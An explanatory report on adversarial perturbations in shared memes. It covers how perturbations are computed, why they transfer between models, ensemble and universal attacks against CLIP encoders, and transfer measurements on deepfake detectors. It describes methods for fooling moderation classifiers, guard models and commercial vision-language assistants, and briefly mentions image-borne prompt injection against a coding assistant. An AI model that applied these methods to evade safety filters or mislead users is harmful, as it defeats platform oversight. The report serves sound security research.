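# Adversarial perturbations in shared memes: could one image make many recognition systems fail at once?

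## What is an adversarial image, and what would an attack through memes require?

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misidentifies its content while people still see the original. The alteration, called a perturbation, is a pattern of small changes to the pixel values that the attacker calculates using a model. With a suitable perturbation, a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to people, but a program that sorts pictures by content may label it a toaster or a weapon. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these and other deliberate attempts to make learning systems fail, and of defences against them.

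A meme is a picture, usually with a caption, that users save, crop and post again, so one file can reach millions of screens and pass through many automated systems. If the picture carried a perturbation, several of those systems might misread it, which is called joint failure. Joint failure on a large scale would depend on several separate conditions, and most research addresses only one or two of them at a time.

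### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a table of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image classifier multiplies these numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear step, and repeats the procedure over many layers. The last layer produces one score for each label on the classifier's list, and the program reports the label with the highest score. A yes-or-no filter needs only one score. A violence filter, for example, flags a picture as violent if its score is above a set threshold.

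The scores change gradually as the pixel values change, but the label changes abruptly. Small changes can bring a picture close to the line between two labels without affecting its label, and one more small change can then take it across. Random changes rarely move a picture far in a useful direction, so the attacker calculates which changes to make. During training, engineers use calculus to find how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. An attacker who has a copy of the model can keep the weights fixed and use the same calculus to find how each pixel value should change to increase the error. The result is a direction, up or down, for every value in the image.

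### The perturbation and its budget

The survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, gives the standard definition. Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation. The adversarial image is

x′ = x + δ

and the attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's error on x′ as large as possible, subject to a limit on its size. In the most common version the limit applies to each pixel value separately:

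|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value.

Many classifiers take in colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A common limit on the change to each value is ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. A value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. With 17 settings for each value, the number of different images within the limit has more than 185,000 digits, and the attacker needs only one that works.

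*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small steps can be enough. A single-layer classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Every change pushes the score up, so it rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no value changes by more than ε. For a 224 × 224 image with three color values per pixel and a budget of 8/255 (on a scale where full brightness is 1), the rise is about 4,700 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the score by ε × m × √n, or about 12 times m. The calculated pattern moves it nearly 400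 times as far.

Real image classifiers have many layers and are not simple sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they still behave fairly linearly, because engineers choose components that are easy to train, and that roughly the same arithmetic applies. This may not be the whole explanation, but calculated changes do cause more errors than random ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on images of handwritten digits. With random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Perturbations calculated against particular classifiers, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, reduced their accuracy to zero.

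The budget is an imperfect measure of how visible a change is. Guo and colleagues show a photograph of a robin that a classifier called VGG-19 recognised with 98% confidence. The classifier mislabelled the photograph after a change of at most 4/255 per value, which people cannot see. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, in one of their tests on handwritten digits. People can still read such digits easily, but they would notice that the images had been altered. Szegedy and colleagues instead measured the total change and looked for the smallest one that would produce a chosen label.

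These choices affect how to interpret the attack success rate, the usual measure of an attack. It is the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong answer that the test counts as success. A 90% success rate at a budget of 0.25 describes a very different danger from the same rate at 4/255.

### From spam filters to chatbots

People were fooling learning systems before those systems could recognise images well. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. NIST classes adversarial images as "evasion", an attack on a finished model, and separates them from "poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with a model's training data. A meme that corrupted a future model because a company had collected it as training data would be poisoning.

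The modern form of the attack dates from 2013, when two groups developed it independently. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted in 2017) used gradient descent to alter malicious samples until a classifier labelled them legitimate. The method worked against classifiers of handwritten digits and a detector of malicious PDF files. The paper also notes that a careful attacker aims for a sample the classifier mislabels with high confidence, because a defender can catch one that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

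Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", studied larger image networks. For every picture they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. A leading classifier of the time labelled every altered picture in one set an ostrich. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with different designs or training data. Without this property, called transfer, there would be little reason to worry about adversarial images in memes.

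Later work made the attack faster and more general. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced a slow search with a single step of calculation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, showed that a single pattern could make a network misclassify most natural images it was added to, and that such patterns also worked well on other networks. This may matter for memes because an attacker with a universal perturbation would not need a new calculation for each picture. Other groups used physical objects, misleading face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road sign classifier with stickers.

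For about a decade, adversarial images had few practical consequences. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) concede that critics could fairly ask why it mattered if a classifier mistook a panda for a gibbon. They argue that the attack has hardly changed but matters more now, because people ask AI models about pictures and tend to believe the answers. Using a technique from 2016 and, in most tests, a budget of 8/255, they fooled commercial models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

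### What the attacker knows and wants

An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target model's internal weights, and black-box if not. White-box access makes an attacker more powerful, since they can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the score. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can have white-box access to those models. Intermediate cases, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights, are what NIST calls gray-box.

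Without the weights, an attacker has two main options. One is to send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to refine the attack. NIST reports that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other is to make the image using a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect, and rely on transfer, meaning that the image also fools the target. Biggio and colleagues described this approach in 2013 as "limited knowledge", with the attacker training a substitute classifier on similar data. A surrogate is the more natural choice for a meme, because queries help against one known service that accepts them from outsiders, whereas a circulating meme may meet filters that nobody outside the company can query.

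An attack can also be targeted, meaning it aims for one particular wrong answer, or untargeted, meaning any wrong answer will do. Making a system label a cat as a weapon is targeted, and is generally harder than making it label the cat as anything other than a cat. This distinction affects what it means for systems to fail together. If ten systems give ten different wrong answers to the same meme, they have all failed, and search results might be worse for it. But to get the meme removed everywhere as violent content, the attacker would need all ten to make much the same mistake.

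### Malware and hidden text are different problems

News reports about "malicious memes" usually describe images that carry hidden data for malware, rather than adversarial images. Trend Micro's *Malicious Memes that Communicate with Malware* describes two memes that appeared on a Twitter account in October 2018, each containing a hidden command. Malware already on a victim's computer downloaded the memes, extracted the command and took screenshots. The memes could do nothing to a computer without the malware. Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (2026) describes a similar technique, in which a malicious program downloads further components hidden in PNG images.

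An image file can also attack the software that opens it. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found Android spyware inside malformed image files that attackers had apparently sent over WhatsApp. The files exploited a flaw in Samsung's image-processing library, which Samsung fixed with an update in April 2025. An adversarial image instead exploits errors in what a model has learned. It is a valid file containing an ordinary picture, and every program that handles it runs as intended, so a virus scanner would find nothing wrong with it.

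Images containing hidden instructions are more closely related to adversarial images. In July 2026, TechNews reported on researchers who had embedded commands in a PNG file to steer an AI coding assistant (*惡意程式碼不用藏在程式裡，研究：一張圖片就能讓 AI 助理偷走專案機密*, 2026). This is prompt injection, which works because a model treats text in its input as instructions. Words written into a picture, faintly or in plain view, work the same way: the model reads them correctly but follows them when it should not. An adversarial image of the kind that Zhang and colleagues study instead makes the model misread the picture and then respond appropriately to the wrong content. They conclude that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect against such images, because the model detects nothing it should refuse.

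### Which machines read shared images

The oldest group is moderation classifiers, which score a picture for categories such as nudity or violence. Some platforms build their own, and others buy the service. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) examines three commercial classifiers: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch.

Guard models do a similar job more flexibly. They label requests or posts safe or unsafe, and can assess a picture together with its accompanying text. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard checks requests before they reach a larger model. If the guard returns a verdict such as "unsafe, S1: Violent Crimes", the service rejects the request and the larger model never receives it. Llama Guard 3 Vision produces verdicts in this form and is one of the guards with published weights.

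Google, Bing and Yandex all offer reverse image search, which takes a picture and looks for related ones. On X, users can ask the chatbot Grok whether the photograph in a post is genuine, and people give ChatGPT pictures with all kinds of questions. These assistants are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Some systems also work as agents, which act on a computer or online as well as answering questions. A shopping agent compares product photographs before it recommends or buys something, and an agent that works from screenshots also processes any memes on the page.

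Most newer systems have no fixed list of labels for an attacker to target. They contain a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. Images with similar content get similar embeddings. The attack is easy to adapt to these systems. The attacker looks for a perturbation, within the same budget, that brings one image's embedding close to another's. Whatever the model then writes about the cat is based on an embedding that represents something else. Zhang and colleagues made their images this way, using public encoders as surrogates.

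The systems also differ in how often they process a given meme. A platform's filter can run on every upload, while an assistant processes a meme only when a user asks about it, and most memes never prompt a question. An attack would therefore have more chances to fool filters, but each wrong answer from an assistant goes to someone who wanted to know.

### Five conditions for a mass attack

For a perturbed meme to cause errors on a large scale, five things have to be true of it.

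1. A machine must read the image. A joke that passes between friends in a private chat may never meet a classifier.
2. The perturbation must survive upload processing, which is the resizing, filtering and compression that a platform applies to a posted image. All of these change pixel values, and the perturbation consists of nothing but small differences in pixel values. A meme may go through the process many times.
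3. It must transfer to models that the attacker has not seen.
4. Several systems must fail on the same image. One wrong answer from one chatbot is an incident, and not yet a mass failure.
5. The errors must have consequences. If a filter gives a cat picture a slightly odd score and nobody acts on it, the attack has achieved nothing.

Transfer and joint failure are easy to confuse because both concern more than one model. Suppose that each of five systems misreads 60% of a batch of adversarial images. If their errors are independent, all five fail together on only about 8% of the images. If every system misreads the same images, the figure is 60%, and if the errors fall on different images, it can be zero. Most papers report success rates for single models, which are not enough to distinguish these cases. Errors can also spread from one system to another. Zhang and colleagues point out that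 reverse image search may not help an assistant check a picture, because the same perturbation can corrupt the search results.

The consequences depend largely on what the operator has built around the model. The same false alarm might lead one company to send a post to a human reviewer and another to delete it automatically. Shi and colleagues worry about the slower effects of repeated false alarms, such as users losing patience with a safety filter and switching it off.

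Shi and colleagues describe the published scenario closest to an attack by meme. An attacker perturbs harmless pictures, such as landscapes and pets, and posts them on social media or image-sharing sites. Unsuspecting users download the pictures and include them in requests to an AI service, and the guard model rejects the requests. The attacker never touches the service and does not know what the users will write. But Shi and colleagues assume white-box access to the guard, which is realistic for guards with published weights and means the attack does not have to transfer from another model. Someone who releases a meme to the public cannot count on such access, because they do not know which systems will process it and will not have the weights for most of them.

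## Why can an image made to fool one model fool another?

Someone who posts a perturbed meme has to calculate the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on systems other people built. It isn't obvious why it would, since the calculation uses only the surrogate's weights and separately trained models have different weights. Researchers have observed this effect, called transfer, since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. A very simple model shows what transfer requires, and the disagreement is mostly about why real models meet that requirement.

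### A worked example with two linear models

Take a single-layer classifier again, and suppose its total is a violence filter's score. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,528 inputs, ε = 8/255 and every weight either 0.001 or −0.001, the score rises by about 4.7.

A second filter receives the same image. Its weights are also of size 0.001, but their signs match the first filter's on only 60% of the inputs. The perturbation pushes the second score up on those inputs and down by the same amount per input on the other 40%. The net effect is an upward push equal to that from 20% of the inputs, which raises the second score by about 0.94. If the signs match on 50% of the inputs, the pushes cancel and the score does not change. Below 50%, the score falls, and the second filter becomes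 more confident that the picture is harmless.

Whether 0.94 is enough depends on how far the picture's score was from the second filter's threshold. If the score needed to rise by 0.5, agreement on about 55% of the inputs would be enough. If it needed to rise by 2, the image would easily fool the first filter but would not fool the second.

Agreement on 60% is far more than chance would produce. Two filters with unrelated signs would typically differ from 50% agreement by only about 0.13 percentage points, which would produce a shift of about 0.01. Small resemblances between models add up over many inputs, just as small pixel changes do.

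The example leaves out much about deep networks. Because they have non-linear steps, no fixed list of weights connects the pixels to the score. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes. The gradient differs from picture to picture and changes as the perturbation grows. Its entries also vary in size, so agreement on the large ones matters more. A classifier with a thousand labels can go wrong in many ways, and a second model may pick a different wrong label from the first. Most importantly, the example assumes the 60% without explaining why two separately trained models should agree on more than half of their inputs.

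### Aligned gradients and nearby boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial images transfer because learning algorithms generalise. Models that learn the same task from different samples of data should arrive at similar weights, and deep networks should roughly resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. This would also explain why models often agree on the wrong answer. To test the idea, they used a deep network to make adversarial images of digits and gave them to two shallow classifiers. One was close to linear, and the other was a radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear and gives confident answers only near stored reference points. When a shallow classifier and the deep network both got a digit wrong, the near-linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the non-linear one did so 54.3%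 of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer but not all of it.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this idea into a formula. They treated the target's error as linear near the original image and limited the total size of the perturbation to ε. The perturbation then increases the target's error by

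ε × S × R.

S is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target generally is to small changes. R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It equals 1 if the surrogate is the target and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. In the example with two filters, R is 0.2, so the second score moved a fifth as far as the first.

Demontis and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and never queried the targets. The better a pair's gradients aligned, the more of its white-box strength the attack kept when transferred. Results for Android malware detectors were similar. The digit attacks also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to align. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if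 one pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack happened to raise that value from 0 to 0.028. Targets can therefore have weaknesses of their own that almost any perturbation will trigger.

Results on larger networks fit the formula less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. For most photographs, the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to each other, so R was close to 0, yet most untargeted adversarial images still transferred.

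Two things could reconcile this with the formula. First, even a small cosine can have an effect. In the linear example, with a cosine of 0.05, the second score would still move by about 0.24, nearly twenty times as far as it would by chance. Second, Liu and colleagues used strong perturbations, with a typical change of about 23 steps out of 255, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. Over the larger distance, the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to where the image will end up.

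Whether one image fools several networks then depends on where each network's boundary lies, the line beyond which its label changes. Liu and colleagues mapped the area around a photograph of an anemone fish, moving away from it along one network's gradient and along a random direction, and marked where each of five networks still gave the right label. The five areas had much the same shape. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between networks' boundaries on handwritten digits. In the adversarial direction, an image was on average 1.64 from the first network's boundary, and the boundaries of two networks were only about 0.32 apart. A perturbation that went modestly past the first boundary therefore usually crossed the second as well.

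Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many independent directions of change to an image would fool a network. For two simple networks, they found an average of about 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first, of which about 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, the figures were only about 15 and 2. So networks of some designs can share far fewer of these directions than others, although an attacker could still use even two.

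### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

If transfer happens because models have nearby decision boundaries, something must bring those boundaries close together. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the data does. They define a feature as any calculation that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation that the budget allows, and non-robust otherwise. Standard training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it. If photographs of cats share a faint pattern that photographs of dogs lack, two companies using such photographs will probably both train models that use the pattern. A perturbation that fakes it would then fool both models.

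The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took training photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, perturbed each one until a standard classifier mislabelled it, and then relabelled the photograph with that wrong answer. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary pictures with incorrect labels. They trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% of them right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

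Gabriel Goh, whose analysis Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that traces of visible content leaking into the new labels could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by choosing the wrong labels with a fixed rule instead of at random, so that, for instance, every dog was labeled a cat. Anything the new classifier learned from the visible dogs would then lead it to the wrong answer in the test. It still got 43.7% right, so the useful information must have come from the perturbations. They therefore contain real evidence about the labels, not just noise that confuses one network.

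To connect this with transfer, they trained five network designs on the second collection, whose perturbations came from a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from that collection were also those that ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often. Five designs are not many, but the explanation predicts this pattern.

Tramèr and colleagues had already found that an attacker can sometimes do without a surrogate. They calculated the average handwritten 3 and the average handwritten 7, then changed each digit's pixels along the difference between the two. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Some of the altered digits showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read them easily. Averages work unusually well for centred digits on a plain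 background, so this simple attack would probably be less effective on photographs.

The account of Ilyas and colleagues does not cover every adversarial image. They note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one model but do not transfer, and that a classifier trained on these learns nothing useful. So some perturbations do exploit a quirk of one model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the division between non-robust and more robust features, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns.

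Two models can also learn from the same data and rely on different parts of it. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear classifier cannot use this signal, because neither pixel alone distinguishes a 3 from a 7. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, came to depend on it. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial images transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, both were still easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one had no effect on the other, so an attacker would have needed to combine two perturbations to make both fail on the same image. It is unclear how often real image collections contain similar signals.

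A newer theory, proposed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), traces the weakness to how networks store what they learn. Networks represent more concepts than they can store separately. ResNet-18, for example, scores 1,000 labels using only 512 internal numbers. The concepts therefore overlap, which is called superposition, and activating one partly activates others. An attacker can use the overlaps to raise a label's score through inputs that should have little to do with it. In one image test, the perturbation that made the classifier mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

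Stevinson and colleagues built toy networks in which they could control how much the classes overlapped. When a network had enough room to keep its classes separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they squeezed seven classes into two dimensions, attacks worked, and transfer depended on whether two networks had arranged the classes in the same way. With unrelated inputs, each network developed its own arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a fixed circular order, the networks developed almost identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Image classifiers trained from different random starting points also developed similar overlaps, but these transfer rates come from the toy networks. The researchers say that superposition is enough to create the weakness, but do not claim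 that it is always the cause.

The two theories conflict over what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends on the data and the changes an attacker may make. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. The first theory suggests that a defender should change the training data, while the second suggests giving networks more room to represent features. Both theories predict much the same thing for a meme processed by many unknown systems, which is that models trained on similar data will tend to share weaknesses.

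### Shared designs and shared starting points

Similar design ought to help too, but the evidence is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between close relatives, such as a small and a larger version of the same network. Liu and colleagues tested five networks, including three ResNets, which differ mainly in depth. Images made to fool one ResNet did not reliably fool the others more often than images made to fool an unrelated network did. However, when Liu and colleagues altered the anemone fish photograph along the unrelated network's gradient, the first wrong answer from all three ResNets was "orange". Related networks may therefore be more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when an image made to fool one is no more likely to fool the others.

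The type of attack also seems to matter. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended on the pair of detectors. With one attack, it depended more on whether they shared an underlying network design, and with another, more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. According to the study, a low success rate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match. A company whose filter withstands images made with one surrogate therefore cannot conclude that it would withstand images made with a better one.

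Shared pretraining is probably the most relevant kind of similarity for deployed systems. Developers often take a public network already trained on a huge collection of images and adjust it for their own task. The adjusted model keeps many of the original features, including fragile ones. An attacker who downloads the public network therefore has a close surrogate for a system they have never seen.

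Models that give the same answers can also differ internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal numbers are arranged differently. Any change to the pixels affects both equally, but a change made directly to one network's internal numbers will usually fail on the other. The paper offers this as a reason why images that jailbreak one vision-language model, making it ignore its safety rules, rarely work on another.

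### Overfitting, and why several surrogates help

A gradient reflects some features that many models share and others peculiar to the model it came from. An attacker who works with one surrogate cannot tell them apart. The longer the calculation runs, the more the image can depend on the surrogate's peculiarities, because they increase the surrogate's error just as well as the shared features do. This is called overfitting, the same term used when a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

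*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares adversarial images made on ResNet-50 in one large step with images made in ten small steps, under the same limit on how much the image could change. The ten-step images fooled ResNet-50 more often than the one-step images (99.6% compared with 49.2%), but they fooled another network, VGG-16, less often (36.5% compared with 54.6%). The extra steps had fitted the perturbation more closely to ResNet-50, which made it less effective against other networks.

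Demontis and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the surrogate's error. In a complicated model, the error can rise and fall sharply over short distances, so the attacker's search may stop on a narrow peak that exists only in that model. Even retraining the same design on a new sample of similar data may remove the peak. Simpler models have smoother errors, and in the digit tests their perturbations transferred better on average. Liu and colleagues found something like a narrow peak in one of their maps. VGG-16 mislabelled the fish in a small hole inside the area where it was otherwise correct, and none of the other four networks had such a hole. An adversarial image that landed there would fool only VGG-16, with very little distortion.

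Using several surrogates reduces the problem because their peculiarities partly cancel. Suppose the filters in the linear example share a pattern of signs, and each matches it on about 72% of the inputs, with the mismatches falling at random. Any two filters then agree on about 60%, as before. An attacker with one surrogate moves that surrogate's score by 4.7 and an unseen filter's score by 0.94. An attacker with five surrogates follows the majority sign at each input. This moves each surrogate's score by only about 2.5, but it increases the change in the unseen filter's score from 0.94 to about 1.5.

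The gain from using more surrogates is limited, because even a perfect copy of the shared pattern would match the unseen filter on only 72% of the inputs and move its score by about 2.1. The gain also depends on the surrogates deviating from the pattern in different places, so five near-copies of one model would be little better than a single one.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, using several surrogates helped most with targeted attacks. Images made on a single network made another network give the attacker's chosen label in at most 4% of cases. Images made on four networks together did so on the fifth in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network was left out. The four-network perturbations in this test were somewhat stronger, so the extra surrogates don't account for all of the improvement. In untargeted attacks, the four-network images fooled other networks more often than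 the single-network images did, even though their perturbations were weaker. Adding surrogates helps less when one already works well. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) fooled an unseen network with 93% and 91% of small CIFAR-10 images using two surrogates separately, and with 96% using both together.

An attacker can apply the same principle with a single surrogate by averaging the perturbation calculation over randomly altered copies of the image, which differ slightly in position or size, for example. Classifying a shifted picture is equivalent to using a slightly different classifier on the original, so each altered copy behaves like another surrogate. Averaging cancels out weaknesses that appear only at one exact arrangement of pixels and keeps those that persist across the copies. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021)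 used a related method that combines the attack directions from many neighbouring versions of an image, and reported better transfer than earlier methods. However, all the copies still pass through one set of weights, so averaging cannot remove a weakness that is peculiar to the surrogate but appears on every copy.

### One pattern for many pictures

In the linear example, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 4.7 whether the image is a cat or a landscape. A linear classifier therefore has a universal perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient differs between images, so a pattern calculated for one should be less effective on another. Goodfellow and colleagues still expected perturbations to carry over between images, because they found that the direction of a change matters more than its exact starting point.

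Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed this for large image networks in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (first released in 2016, published at a conference in 2017). To find such a pattern, an attacker looks for a single δ, within the usual budget, that causes errors on as many pictures in a large collection as possible. A pattern that works on thousands of pictures cannot depend on the details of any one of them, just as one that fools a group of surrogates cannot depend on the details of any one model. It has to exploit a general weakness of the network instead. If other networks learned similar features from similar data, they probably share that weakness, which would explain why the paper's patterns, all untargeted, also worked on other networks.

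Recent work targets image-text encoders, which are more widely shared than the classifiers of 2017. The best known is CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. Many newer systems contain a CLIP encoder or one derived from it. Developers can adapt the same encoder to many tasks, so one pattern that corrupts its embeddings could cause errors in systems that otherwise have little in common.

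*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) calls an adversarial pattern "super transferable" if it meets all of four conditions: it works on pictures it was not calculated for, on unseen models, on several kinds of image, and on more than one task. The paper presents a method for producing such a pattern against CLIP. It also reports that the first universal attack on CLIP encoders, in 2023, assumed that the attacker had the public encoder from which the developers had derived the target, while two attacks from 2024 did not assume this.

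*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes UnivIntruder, an attack that pushes models toward a wrong answer the attacker chooses. It uses a single public CLIP model and public images that need not resemble the target model's training data. Because CLIP puts text and images in the same space, the attacker can describe the wanted answer in words instead of collecting pictures of it. The resulting pattern misled a wide range of models, although the attack had no access to their training data and never queried them. This is closer to what a mass false alarm would require, since many filters would have to make the same mistake.

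A reusable pattern would make an attack by meme easier, because one person could calculate it once and people with no knowledge of machine learning could then add it to any picture. Reuse would also help because users put new captions on popular templates and make new pictures in the same style, faster than an attacker could calculate a new pattern for each variant.

On any given picture, a universal pattern does at most as much damage to the surrogate as the best pattern calculated for that picture with the same budget, and usually less. Reuse also helps defenders. If thousands of different pictures carry the same pattern, a platform that collects enough of them can average them, which blurs the pictures together and makes the pattern visible.

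## How often does one image fool several classifiers at once?

Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, but only measurement can show how often one image fools several of them. Most researchers have measured the simplest case, where they create an image using one model and test it on one other. Their success rates range from under 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the attack, how much it may change the image, and how closely the two models are related. Few have counted how often several models fail on the same image, although the rates from two-model tests put limits on that number.

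### Sixty deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 of these detectors for *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, published in September 2026. They trained one for every combination of six backbones (the network designs at the core of a detector), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Three backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers, a newer design that divides a picture into patches. The pretraining used either ImageNet photographs or a face recognition task. Four of the training sets each contained a different kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four kinds.

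The researchers then perturbed each of 2,000 manipulated pictures against every detector in turn, with a budget of 8/255, so that the detector would call it authentic. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing models, and a second attack that averages its calculation over slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the picture. This produced 240,000 adversarial images, which they tried on all 60 detectors. Transfer from detector A to detector B can differ from transfer in the other direction, so there are 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. An attempt counted only if the target had recognised the original picture as fake.

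Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector they were calculated on. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average, and the averaging attack 19.5%.

Mamede and colleagues investigated what makes a pair vulnerable by comparing pairs that shared a characteristic with pairs that did not, keeping the other characteristics fixed. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

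| Shared by both detectors | AutoAttack | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Same pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Same training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Same broad design (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |

After pretraining, the researchers retrained every layer of each detector on deepfakes, but attacks were still much more likely to transfer between detectors that shared a starting point. No group of detectors was consistently better as a surrogate than as a target, so an attacker could not pick one surrogate that would work well against every detector.

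Even before any attack, a typical detector given one real and one fake picture from a mixed test set rated the fake as more suspicious only about 75% of the time. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Why an average can hide a weak point

Suppose a company tests its filter with images made using ten surrogates. Images from nine of them never fool the filter, and images from the tenth fool it 70% of the time. The average success rate is only 7%, but an attacker who happens to use the tenth surrogate will succeed most of the time.

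Mamede and colleagues also tested whether each picture had at least one version that fooled a given target detector, which their averages did not show. They counted versions made on any of the other 59 detectors with either attack. At least one version worked for 96% of pictures on average, and for 63% on the most resistant detector. When they excluded versions made on detectors that shared the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's manipulated training pictures, the average was still 64%.

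These figures are upper bounds, because an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version to use. They also describe a different problem from a mass attack, in which one version of a meme reaches many systems. The 96% comes from trying up to 118 versions of a picture on one detector.

The same problem has appeared in ballot reading. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Some that best resisted attacks aimed at them alone still misread adversarial images made using other models.

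Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that no organisation can test for every weakness its model might share with others. They recommend testing with several surrogates, including at least one that processes images much as the target does and at least one that does not. They propose this as a framework and do not report an experiment showing how many weaknesses it would catch.

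### A benchmark of more than 100 attacks

Attacks designed to transfer can do far better than those in the deepfake study. Wang and colleagues reviewed over 100 such attacks and tested them under the same conditions, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They used 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of Mamede and colleagues. The targets were eight ordinary classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defended ones.

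The benchmark's averages include the surrogate, which inflates them, and the defended models, which mostly lower them. Against the seven ordinary classifiers that the attacker had not used, the basic multi-step attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average, and the strongest attack about 96%. The target mattered much more for the basic attack, which fooled VGG-16 with 36.5% of images but a vision transformer with only 7.5%. The strongest attack fooled them with 98.8% and 90.6% of images, respectively.

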